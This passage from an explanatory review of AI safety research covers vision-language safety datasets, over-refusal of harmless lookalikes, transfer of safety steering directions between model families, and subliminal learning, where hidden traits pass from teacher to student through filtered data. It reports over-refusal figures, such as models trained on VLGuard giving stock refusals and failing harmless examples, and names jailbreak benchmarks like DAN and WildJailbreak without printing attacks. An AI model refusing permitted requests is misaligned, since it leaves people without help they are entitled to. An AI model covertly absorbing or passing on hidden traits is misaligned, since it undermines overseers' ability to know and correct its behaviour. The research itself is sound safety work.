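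Lou and colleagues then trained three open-weight models on three existing safety datasets. VLGuard mainly teaches refusals, MIS teaches the reasoned answers used in MIRage, and SPA-VL contains pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each figure in the table is the pass rate on 200 examples, with dangerous examples first and harmless ones second.

| Training | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO |
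|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 94.0% | 33.0% / 100% | 28.5% / 97.5% |
| VLGuard | 29.5% / 54.5% | 43.5% / 94.5% | 19.0% / 95.5% |
| MIS | 24.5% / 94.5% | 39.0% / 100% | 37.0% / 99.5% |
| SPA-VL | 41.0% / 100% | 35.0% / 100% | 42.5% / 99.0% |

On average, SPA-VL raised the pass rate on dangerous examples by 8.3 points and MIS raised it by 2.3, while VLGuard lowered it by 0.5. SPA-VL was the only dataset that helped all three models. With 200 examples, each rate has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

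These effects are small for datasets that work well on more familiar tests. Training on MIRage removed nearly all failures on its own test cases, whether the pictures were real or generated, but models trained on the same data still missed more than 60% of everyday dangers. Lou and colleagues used their own training settings, which may account for some of the difference. The everyday dangers also involve different content, such as spoiled food rather than crimes and weapons, and require a different response.

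Models trained on VLGuard often gave stock refusals, which is why Llama's pass rate on harmless examples fell by nearly 40 points. Models trained on MIS avoided refusals but often failed to identify the danger.

For two of the models, a simple instruction to refuse unsafe questions and give a reason worked about as well as training. It raised InternVL's pass rate on dangerous examples to 46.0%, higher than training on any of the three datasets did, and Qwen's to 41.5%. But it lowered Llama's to 24.5% and made Llama fail a third of the harmless examples.

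#### What the models missed

Lou and colleagues also tested the models on the relevant safety facts, such as that people shouldn't eat expired food. The models got more than 80% right, which suggests that they had the knowledge but failed to apply it to pictures. However, every statement in the test was true, so a model that tends to agree would have had an advantage. Including false statements would give a better measure.

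Removing the pictures lowered the pass rates on dangerous examples by only 6.5 to 9.5 points, to between 22% and 24.5%. This is surprising because the benchmark's text is meant to hide the danger. Some questions may still hint at the risk, or the judge may sometimes accept a general warning. In either case, many of the models' passes did not depend on recognising the danger in the picture.

Replacing each picture with a written description helped Llama slightly but lowered the pass rate from 33% to 27.5% for Qwen and from 28.5% to 18.5% for InternVL. Lou and colleagues explain that the danger often lies in a small visual detail that the description leaves out. ShiftDC depends on captions, so it could miss the same details.

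### A real gun that looks like a toy

Safety training for disguised objects is also difficult because the correct response to a disguised weapon may be wrong for a harmless object that looks the same. Liu and colleagues mention a real example, a kit, later banned, that made a working handgun look like a toy.

Suppose a model can't distinguish photos of disguised guns from photos of toy guns. If it blocks 70% of the disguised guns, it will also block 70% of the toys. The share of guns it misses and the share of toys it blocks always add up to 100%, and more training on single photos can't change that. This is the case in the domain-adaptation limit where even the best single rule has a large error.

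In the image-to-3D study, Liu and colleagues added toy guns and other hard negatives to the input filter's training data so that it would learn finer distinctions, such as material and texture. A disguise changes those same features, so teaching a filter to accept toys can also teach it to accept real guns that look like toys, although real photos of the two usually differ in some way. This problem is weaker for knuckle dusters, which are dangerous because of their shape.

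The usual reply is that, besides a single picture, a model could use the context, other views of the object or, if it is a generator, the finished output.

#### Context

Context can change the probability that an image shows something harmful but still leave the answer uncertain. In an invented example, 1 in 100 photos of apparent toy guns shows a real gun, and a suspicious phrase accompanies 60% of the real guns and 5% of the toys. When the phrase appears, the chance that the gun is real rises from 1% to about 11%. Blocking every request that contains the phrase would still block about eight photos of toys for each photo of a real gun.

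Qu and colleagues tested whether models use context in this way. For each of the 75 concepts, they wrote one question about a clearly harmful use of the picture and one about an acceptable use. For a picture of a Confederate flag, the acceptable use was a historical documentary about extremist movements. The table shows how often three models judged the pictures unsafe, with the last column calculated from the published accuracy:

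| Model | General question | Harmful use | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 52.1% | 88.3% | 66.6% |
| LLaVA-7B | 37.3% | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| InternLM | 42.4% | 90.8% | 60.1% |

The models distinguished harmful uses from acceptable ones. But all three were more likely to flag the picture when given a description of an acceptable use than when asked a general question, perhaps because the description contained words such as "extremist". Context helped these fairly old models catch harm but did little to protect legitimate requests. A user with a disguised gun could also lie about it, which the experiment did not cover.

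#### Other views

In the image-to-3D study, pictures taken from the side, which could hide a knuckle duster's finger holes, produced less accurate and less dangerous shapes than pictures taken from above or at an angle. Asking for a second view could therefore reveal such a weapon, but it would not help with a gun that looks like a toy from every side.

Liu and colleagues did not test safeguards that combine several photos. The closest they came was their strongest output filter, which examined each finished shape in four orientations. It still did poorly on hard negatives, so more angles do not guarantee a better decision.

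#### The finished output

Checking the finished 3D model is most useful when the danger lies in the shape. If the generator turns a picture of a pendant into an object with four finger holes and a striking edge, a filter can check for those features regardless of the picture's colours and materials. The simple filter based on distances between surface points did well on hard negatives, but there are no separate results for shapes made from disguised pictures, so it is unclear whether the filter can tell those shapes from harmless lookalikes.

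These generators also produce shapes with proportions but no real-world size. The user chooses the size when printing, so the same 3D model could become a small pendant or a weapon that fits a hand.

For guns, whether blocking is correct may depend on the output as well as the input photo. US law requires an orange tip on imitation firearms, and Liu and colleagues found that their printed replicas had no such marking and were hard to tell from real guns in dim light. If a generator turns a harmless photo of a toy into a realistic replica, blocking the result is not clearly a mistake. A fair test would label both the photo and the finished object, and count a blocked toy as over-refusal only if the object would still have looked like a toy.

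## Whether alignment transfers between model families

Even when the inputs stay the same, a safeguard may have to work in another model family. Many papers report that a safeguard "transfers" or "generalises across architectures", but they use these words for three different results:

| What transfers | What developers do | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe | Repeat the whole procedure on each new model | The procedure isn't tied to one design |
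| A finished part | Build a vector, learned prompt or adapter on one model and put it into another | The two models represent harm in compatible ways |
| A trait | Train one model on another's outputs, which don't openly show the trait | The outputs carry hidden information that the new model can absorb |

Moving a finished part from one model to another would save the most work. Models could also pick up good or bad behaviour from each other through data without anyone intending it, but this isn't a safeguard.

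### Repeating the recipe on each model

The cube training worked on Hunyuan3D-2 but failed on Trellis. Training methods for language models have transferred better between families. Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment, for example, made attacks through typed requests succeed less often in several families of vision-language model.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tested a recipe called ROSI on nine language models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They extract a safety direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then build it permanently into the weights. Each weight matrix *W* that adds to the model's main stream of activations becomes

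*W* + α *s* *w*ᵀ

where *s* is the safety direction scaled to length one, *w* is the average row of *W*, and α sets the strength. For a typical input, the extra term pushes the activations slightly towards refusal.

All nine models refused more of 550 harmful instructions after alignment. The gain ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, which already refused 99.8%, to 18.2 points for Yi 6B, which rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. The largest drop in compliance with ordinary harmless instructions was 7.2 points, in the smallest model. These instructions did not sound dangerous, so compliance could fall further on harmless requests that do.

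The recipe amplifies a distinction that the model already makes. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried it on four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. When the researchers extracted the direction in the usual way, refusals of harmful instructions fell by 5 to 17 points in three models and rose by 23 in the fourth. When they extracted it using a system prompt about refusing harmful requests, refusals rose by 22 to 36 points in all four, even though they removed the prompt before testing. A recipe can therefore fail on a new model because of that model's earlier training as well as its design.

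### Moving a safety direction into an image generator

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a safety direction in a language model and used it to make image generators safer.

The first step is to find the direction in the language model. Poppi and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts in six categories of harm. The prompts in a pair describe nearly the same scene, but only one is unsafe. In one pair, a man lies still on a city pavement at night, and in the unsafe version a bloodied corpse lies there. For each prompt, they average the final layer's activations over all the tokens to get a single vector, *h*. The direction is the average difference:

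*v*ₛ = average of [*h*(safe prompt) − *h*(unsafe prompt)]

This direction points from a description of something unsafe towards a description of something similar but safe. Unlike a refusal direction, it should make an image generator draw a milder scene rather than decline.

The second step is to fit a map between the two models. An image generator contains a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and those vectors can have a different length and meaning from the language model's. Poppi and colleagues collected 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia articles and photo captions, used 80% of them to fit the map, and ran each through both models. After subtracting each model's average, they looked for a function *T* that turns the language model's vector for a text into the text encoder's vector for the same text. They compared three types:

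- A rotation, which they call SVD after the calculation that produces it, turns one cloud of points to lie over the other. It preserves lengths and angles as far as the two sizes allow.
- Ridge regression finds the matrix *W* that minimises ‖*W* *H*ₛ − *H*ₜ‖² + λ‖*W*‖², where *H*ₛ and *H*ₜ hold the vectors for all the texts in the two models. It can stretch some directions and shrink others, and the λ term discourages extreme values.
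- A small neural network can also bend the space.

The third step is to set the length of the mapped direction, since a map fitted to harmless texts may stretch or shrink it arbitrarily. Let β be the typical distance of a harmless text from the average in the text encoder, divided by the same distance in the language model (both are medians). Then

*v*ₜ = β ‖*v*ₛ‖ × *T*(*v*ₛ) / ‖*T*(*v*ₛ)‖

The last step is to add the direction to every token of every prompt during generation:

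new *h* = *h* + α *v*ₜ

The strength α was 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the other generators. In an invented example, a typical text lies 10 units from the average in the language model and 40 in the text encoder, so β is 4. A direction 2 units long in the language model becomes 8 units long in the text encoder, and with α at 5 the prompt moves 40 units, as far as a typical text lies from the average. A shift that large could easily disturb more than the harmful content.

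#### Results on four generators

Poppi and colleagues tested the method on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They counted a picture as unsafe if either of two detectors, NudeNet or Q16, flagged it. To measure whether the method made ordinary pictures worse, they generated pictures from 5,000 harmless captions and calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their overall statistics with those of reference pictures. A lower FID is better.

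The table gives the share of unsafe pictures, followed by the FID. The mapped directions come from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 29.2 | 28.6% / 34.5 | 38.4% / 31.5 | 30.4% / 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1% / 31.8 | 29.9% / 36.6 | 22.2% / 42.1 | 17.1% / 45.8 |
| From category names | 14.9% / 38.5 | 17.9% / 33.0 | 40.7% / 31.4 | 28.3% / 31.5 |
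| Computed in the generator's own encoder | 8.5% / 35.3 | 9.6% / 43.5 | 16.3% / 34.6 | 9.1% / 42.1 |
| Mapped by rotation | 3.8% / 34.4 | 3.5% / 49.1 | 8.7% / 43.1 | 0.2% / 73.5 |
| Mapped by ridge regression | 11.0% / 35.5 | 12.4% / 42.4 | 17.1% / 33.9 | 10.5% / 42.2 |
| Mapped by neural network | 11.4% / 34.4 | 12.4% / 41.8 | 18.4% / 33.6 | 12.1% / 42.7 |

The ridge results are the best evidence for transfer. On all four generators, the mapped direction achieved 85% to 96% of the reduction from a direction computed in the generator's own encoder, with almost the same FID. Such a close match on both measures would be unlikely if the direction had lost its meaning in the mapping.

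The neural network did no better than ridge regression, which suggests that a linear map captures most of what the models share. Leaving out the length correction made the directions weaker and less consistent on Flux1-Schnell, the only generator used for that test.

The rotation cut unsafe pictures the most. On Flux1-Schnell, it gave fewer unsafe pictures than the encoder's own direction and a slightly better (lower) FID. On the other three generators, it damaged harmless pictures considerably more than ridge regression did. The results also depended on the source language model. With Mistral 7B, the rotation gave 3.3% unsafe pictures on Flux1-Schnell, but the FID rose to 48.7.

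One possible reason for the damage is that a rotation gives every direction equal weight, including those along which ordinary texts hardly vary, whereas ridge regression gives those less weight because they help little in predicting the encoder's vectors. The rotated direction might therefore push prompts into regions that were rare in the image generator's training data. Poppi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

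#### How much of the gain is damage

On Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector cut the share of unsafe pictures from 30.4% to 17.1%, which is 62% of the reduction achieved by the encoder's own direction. On Qwen-Image, the corresponding figure was 73%. FID rose sharply in both cases, so the random vector probably worked by degrading the pictures.

Much of the rotation's apparent safety on Z-Image-Turbo must come from damage to the generator's output. Its rate of 0.2% is the best in the table, but its FID was 73.5, more than twice the original generator's 31.7. The pictures also matched their captions less well, with a similarity score of 0.249, compared with 0.319 for the original generator and 0.274 for the random vector.

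Damage to the images explains only part of the safety gain. On the two Flux generators, the random vector had almost no effect on safety, while the ridge direction removed well over half of the unsafe pictures. Even on Z-Image-Turbo, the ridge direction produced fewer unsafe pictures than the random vector and a lower FID. The direction clearly matters, but the size of the safety gain is a poor measure of how much of the direction's meaning transferred to the new model. A better comparison would adjust α separately for each direction until the FIDs were equal, then compare the unsafe rates.

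As another baseline, Poppi and colleagues joined the names of the six harm categories into one string, ran it through the generator's encoder, and used the result as a direction. On Flux1-Schnell, this achieved 80% of the ridge direction's reduction in the unsafe rate, though with a higher FID. It had little effect on Z-Image-Turbo and slightly raised the unsafe rate on Qwen-Image. For some encoders, then, a developer can get much of the benefit without transferring anything from another model.

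None of these measurements covers over-refusal on hard negatives. The method adds the same direction to every prompt, so it might also change a request for a picture of a surgeon at work or a Renaissance nude. The FID captions were ordinary and harmless. The detectors are also a weakness, because both gave uneven results on generated pictures in UnsafeBench.

#### Attack prompts, video and larger language models

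The method also worked on 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a benchmark of attacks on image generators. On Flux1-Schnell, the ridge direction lowered the unsafe rate from 27.9% to 6.4%, while the encoder's own direction lowered it to 4.0%. The rotation, which had done best on I2P, did worse than both, at 7.6%.

Poppi and colleagues tested video generation with Wan2.2 on 286 prompts. They report that the share of unsafe videos fell from about 75% to about 7%, but the 75% comes from a test with α at −3, which pushes prompts towards harm. If that setting made the generator produce more unsafe videos, the improvement over the unmodified generator is smaller than these figures imply. They checked only four frames of each video.

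Larger language models did not produce better directions. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave nearly the same results as the 9-billion-parameter version. Directions from larger Llama and Mistral models preserved picture quality better but left more unsafe pictures.

#### What the transfer saves

Poppi and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no unsafe data for the generator. But computing the direction in the generator's own encoder requires only unsafe prompts, not unsafe pictures, and the researchers already had 1,000 pairs of those prompts. Running them through that encoder is simpler than fitting a map on 27,000 other texts and works about as well as the ridge map.

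The transfer saves effort for someone who receives the finished direction without the prompts. For example, a company could share a direction for a sensitive category while keeping the examples private. The result also implies that the models arrange safe and unsafe descriptions in similar ways, since otherwise a map fitted only to harmless text would not carry the difference across.

### Copying a part without a map

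#### ROSI between two sizes of Qwen

Abu Shairah and colleagues tried a simpler kind of transfer. Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B use activation vectors of the same length, so the researchers could put one model's safety direction straight into the other. The table shows attack success rates on three sets of attacks:

| Model and attacks | Original | Own direction | Other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
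| 14B, DAN | 32.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 14B, HarmBench | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| 32B, DAN | 42.0% | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| 32B, HarmBench | 18.4% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

The smaller model did at least as well with the larger model's direction as with its own. The larger model kept 60% to 95% of the benefit when using the smaller model's direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a clearer representation of safety.

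The two models could use the positions differently, so equal length alone doesn't explain this result. Qwen's developers may have trained the models in a way that made their activations line up. But a random vector might also have had some effect, as it did on Z-Image-Turbo, and the swap experiment didn't include one as a control. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed, which rules out severe damage, but the researchers don't report how often the models with swapped directions refused harmless requests.

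#### PromptSafe between versions of Stable Diffusion

In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether both their training method and the trained safeguard transfer between model families. The safeguard is a learned prompt, a vector that the system places in front of the user's encoded words. To train it, they took 572 unsafe prompts and had a language model rewrite each as a safe prompt with a similar meaning. They then adjusted the vector until the image generator treated each unsafe prompt, with the vector in front, much like its safe rewrite. When the system is in use, a small classifier weakens the vector if the user's prompt looks harmless.

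On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average unsafe rate across four categories fell from 38.2% to 2.4%. Unsafe rates were also very low when Jing and colleagues trained new vectors for versions 1.5, 2 and 2.1, so the method transferred well within the Stable Diffusion series.

Moving a finished vector to another model gave more mixed results. A vector trained on version 1.4 remained effective on version 1.5, which has the same type of text encoder. The effect weakened on version 2 and the larger SDXL, both of which have encoders that produce vectors of a different length. Some protection remained, including a reduction of over 18% in the unsafe rate for sexual prompts on SDXL. The account of this test omits how the researchers converted the vector to the new length. If they cut it off or padded it with zeros, part of the remaining effect could be general disruption.

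#### VisuoAlign between vision-language models

The transfer claim in *VisuoAlign* (Li, Zhao and Liu, 2025) is harder to interpret. The method combines fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of cautious reasoning with instructions that make the model check each reasoning step for risk as it answers. Li and colleagues developed it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, then applied it to two other models without further training. Attack success fell from 80% to 42% on InstructBLIP and from 76% to 38% on LLaVA-NeXT.

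The paper doesn't say whether the fine-tuned adapter or just the instructions were moved to the other models. The adapter would fit only if the layers matched. If only the instructions were moved, the experiment shows that a safety prompt works on several models, which is useful but isn't a transfer of learned alignment.

The attack success rate and the "alignment safety rate" are also hard to reconcile. They add up to 100% for the original models, as expected if every reply is either harmful or safe, but to 127% and 128% after the transfer. The two scores must therefore measure different things, and the paper doesn't define them precisely enough for readers to tell which one to trust.

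### Maps between language models

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps between language models for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Earlier maps usually match layers by depth, pairing the middle layer of one model with the middle layer of the other. The new method learns the match instead, building each layer of the target model from a weighted mixture of the source model's layers. The weights can change with the prompt. A second part of the map, shared by all layers, converts the mixture into the target model's format.

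Most layers corresponded to a band of several layers in the other model. Restricting the map to one source layer made it clearly worse. The map's advantage over matching layers by depth was largest between different families, where layers at the same depth are less likely to perform the same function.

Sudakov and colleagues tested on 300 new prompts whether each mapped activation was closer to the target model's real activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other prompt. This was true in 81% to 85% of cases on average, depending on whether the target model was larger, smaller or of the same depth. Model pairs that included Gemma did consistently worse.

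Safety-related directions moved with these maps changed the models' behaviour more than those moved with any other map, but less than directions made for the model itself. This result is weaker than the one for image generators, where ridge regression came close to the encoder's own direction.

They also moved a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations to predict whether the model will answer a trivia question wrongly. The usual score for a probe is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The moved probes averaged 0.66 to 0.69. A map can apparently identify which prompt a model is processing much more reliably than it can carry over a subtle judgement about that prompt. But the original probes may explain some of the weakness, because the comparison doesn't include their scores on their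 own models.

### Traits that pass through training data

Alignment could also pass between models through training data. Publicly available examples of refusals can teach almost any model to refuse, which amounts to reusing the same training method. More surprisingly, a model might pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding every reply that contained anything but numbers, they trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

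Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) explain in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the original study found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. This fits the theory behind the effect. If two models have the same starting weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs also moves its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. The numbers carry the owl preference because producing them involves the same weights. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers would move the weights in a different direction.

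#### Later tests between different models

Tang and colleagues tested whether a shared start is necessary. They used small language models from the Pythia and OLMo series, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. They trained students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal, and control students on numbers from a teacher without that preference. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase among those students.

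| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

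By chance, the share in the middle column would rarely exceed about 4%. Traits can therefore pass between models that don't share starting weights, training data, size or architecture, so the original rule was too strict, but the effect is usually far smaller. The last column includes only students that exceeded the controls, so the typical increase between different models was smaller than it shows.

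Part of the reason may be that the numbers contain a simple signal that any model can learn. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. Between copies of the same model, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Transfer between models in the same family falls between transfer within a single model and transfer across families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one tuned to follow instructions and one to reason at length. A direction for a trait, extracted from either version, helped the other predict text written by a model with that trait. The benefit was smaller for lists of numbers than for ordinary text, but still positive. Directions from a different family did not help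 consistently.

#### Hidden traits and visible traces

Some experiments have found stronger transfer between families. In one variant, called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes every answer that seems to mention the teacher's preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute over this result. Later investigations found that the filtered answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often identify. The trait may therefore have crossed between families because the answers still partly expressed it. In their own tests with numbers, Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

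The training method also matters. Low-rank adaptation, the method used for the cube training, strengthens the effect but isn't its cause, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on it. Feng and colleagues found that smaller adapters make the effect much stronger. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when there was far more data, and Tang and colleagues found the same effect without adapters.

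#### From numbers to pictures

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026) showed that a trait learned from numbers can appear in pictures. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on lists of numbers from teachers with various preferences, then used each copy as the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image. With a cat-loving student as the encoder, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Preferences for colours and art styles had almost no effect on the pictures. Teacher and student shared a base model throughout, so the results don't show transfer between model families.

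The finding most relevant to safety is that a student can pick up the topic of its teacher's trait without the attitude. Students whose teacher *hated* cats made the generator draw more cats, as students of a cat-loving teacher did, though the increase was about half to three-fifths as large. In text, they named the cat as an animal they loved nearly as often (39% compared with 42%). The attitude did transfer for some other traits. For example, students of an owl-hating teacher never named the owl as their favourite. A safety trait is an attitude towards a topic, so if only the topic of weapons transfers, the student may mention weapons more often without becoming any more careful about them.

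### What favours transfer

Transfer works best between models that share a component. PromptSafe's vector worked best where the two image generators had the same text encoder, and hidden traits passed most easily between models with the same starting weights. The results of Poppi and colleagues are weaker evidence of the same pattern. They took directions from three language models. With ridge regression, the direction from Qwen3.5 gave the fewest unsafe pictures on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, whose text encoders are also Qwen models, and the most on the two Flux generators, which use an encoder from another family. However, its lead on Z-Image-Turbo was under 1 percentage point, and on Flux it also damaged pictures less, so it may simply have steered those generators less strongly.

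When two models' activation vectors have the same number of dimensions, developers can copy a direction from one model to the other without a map, as with the two Qwen models in the ROSI test. But models can respond to the same change in opposite ways. A blank image, for instance, made some vision-language models more cautious and others less, so a correction designed for one model could make another worse. A fitted map removes the need for matching dimensions, but developers have to fit a new one for each pair of models and need access to the activations of both.

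Harm that people can put into words also seems easier to transfer. Poppi and colleagues describe their method as moving safety from language models to image and video generators, but it maps from the language model to the generator's text encoder and leaves the part that draws the picture unchanged. Language models and text encoders learn from similar writing, so it isn't surprising that they separate "a man lying still" from "a bloodied corpse" similarly.

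Image-to-3D generators offer no such shortcut, because the user supplies a picture and a few finger holes can make the object dangerous. The difference between a knuckle duster and a chunky four-finger ring is hard to specify in a sentence. Adding one constant vector may also be too blunt to capture such details. In their student models, Amjith and colleagues found that a constant shift could change which animal appeared in a picture but not its colour. That shift was a by-product of training on numbers, so a direction made for the purpose might do more.

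The nearest equivalent for 3D would be a direction in the image encoder, computed from matched pictures of weapons and harmless lookalikes. Two generators with the same image encoder could then share this direction without a map, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 can share a learned prompt. It might work on Trellis, where the cube training failed, because it would change the picture's encoding before the first stage generated any voxels. None of these studies tried it. A fair test would need to compare it with a random vector, which could also make the output harmless just by breaking the 3D shape.
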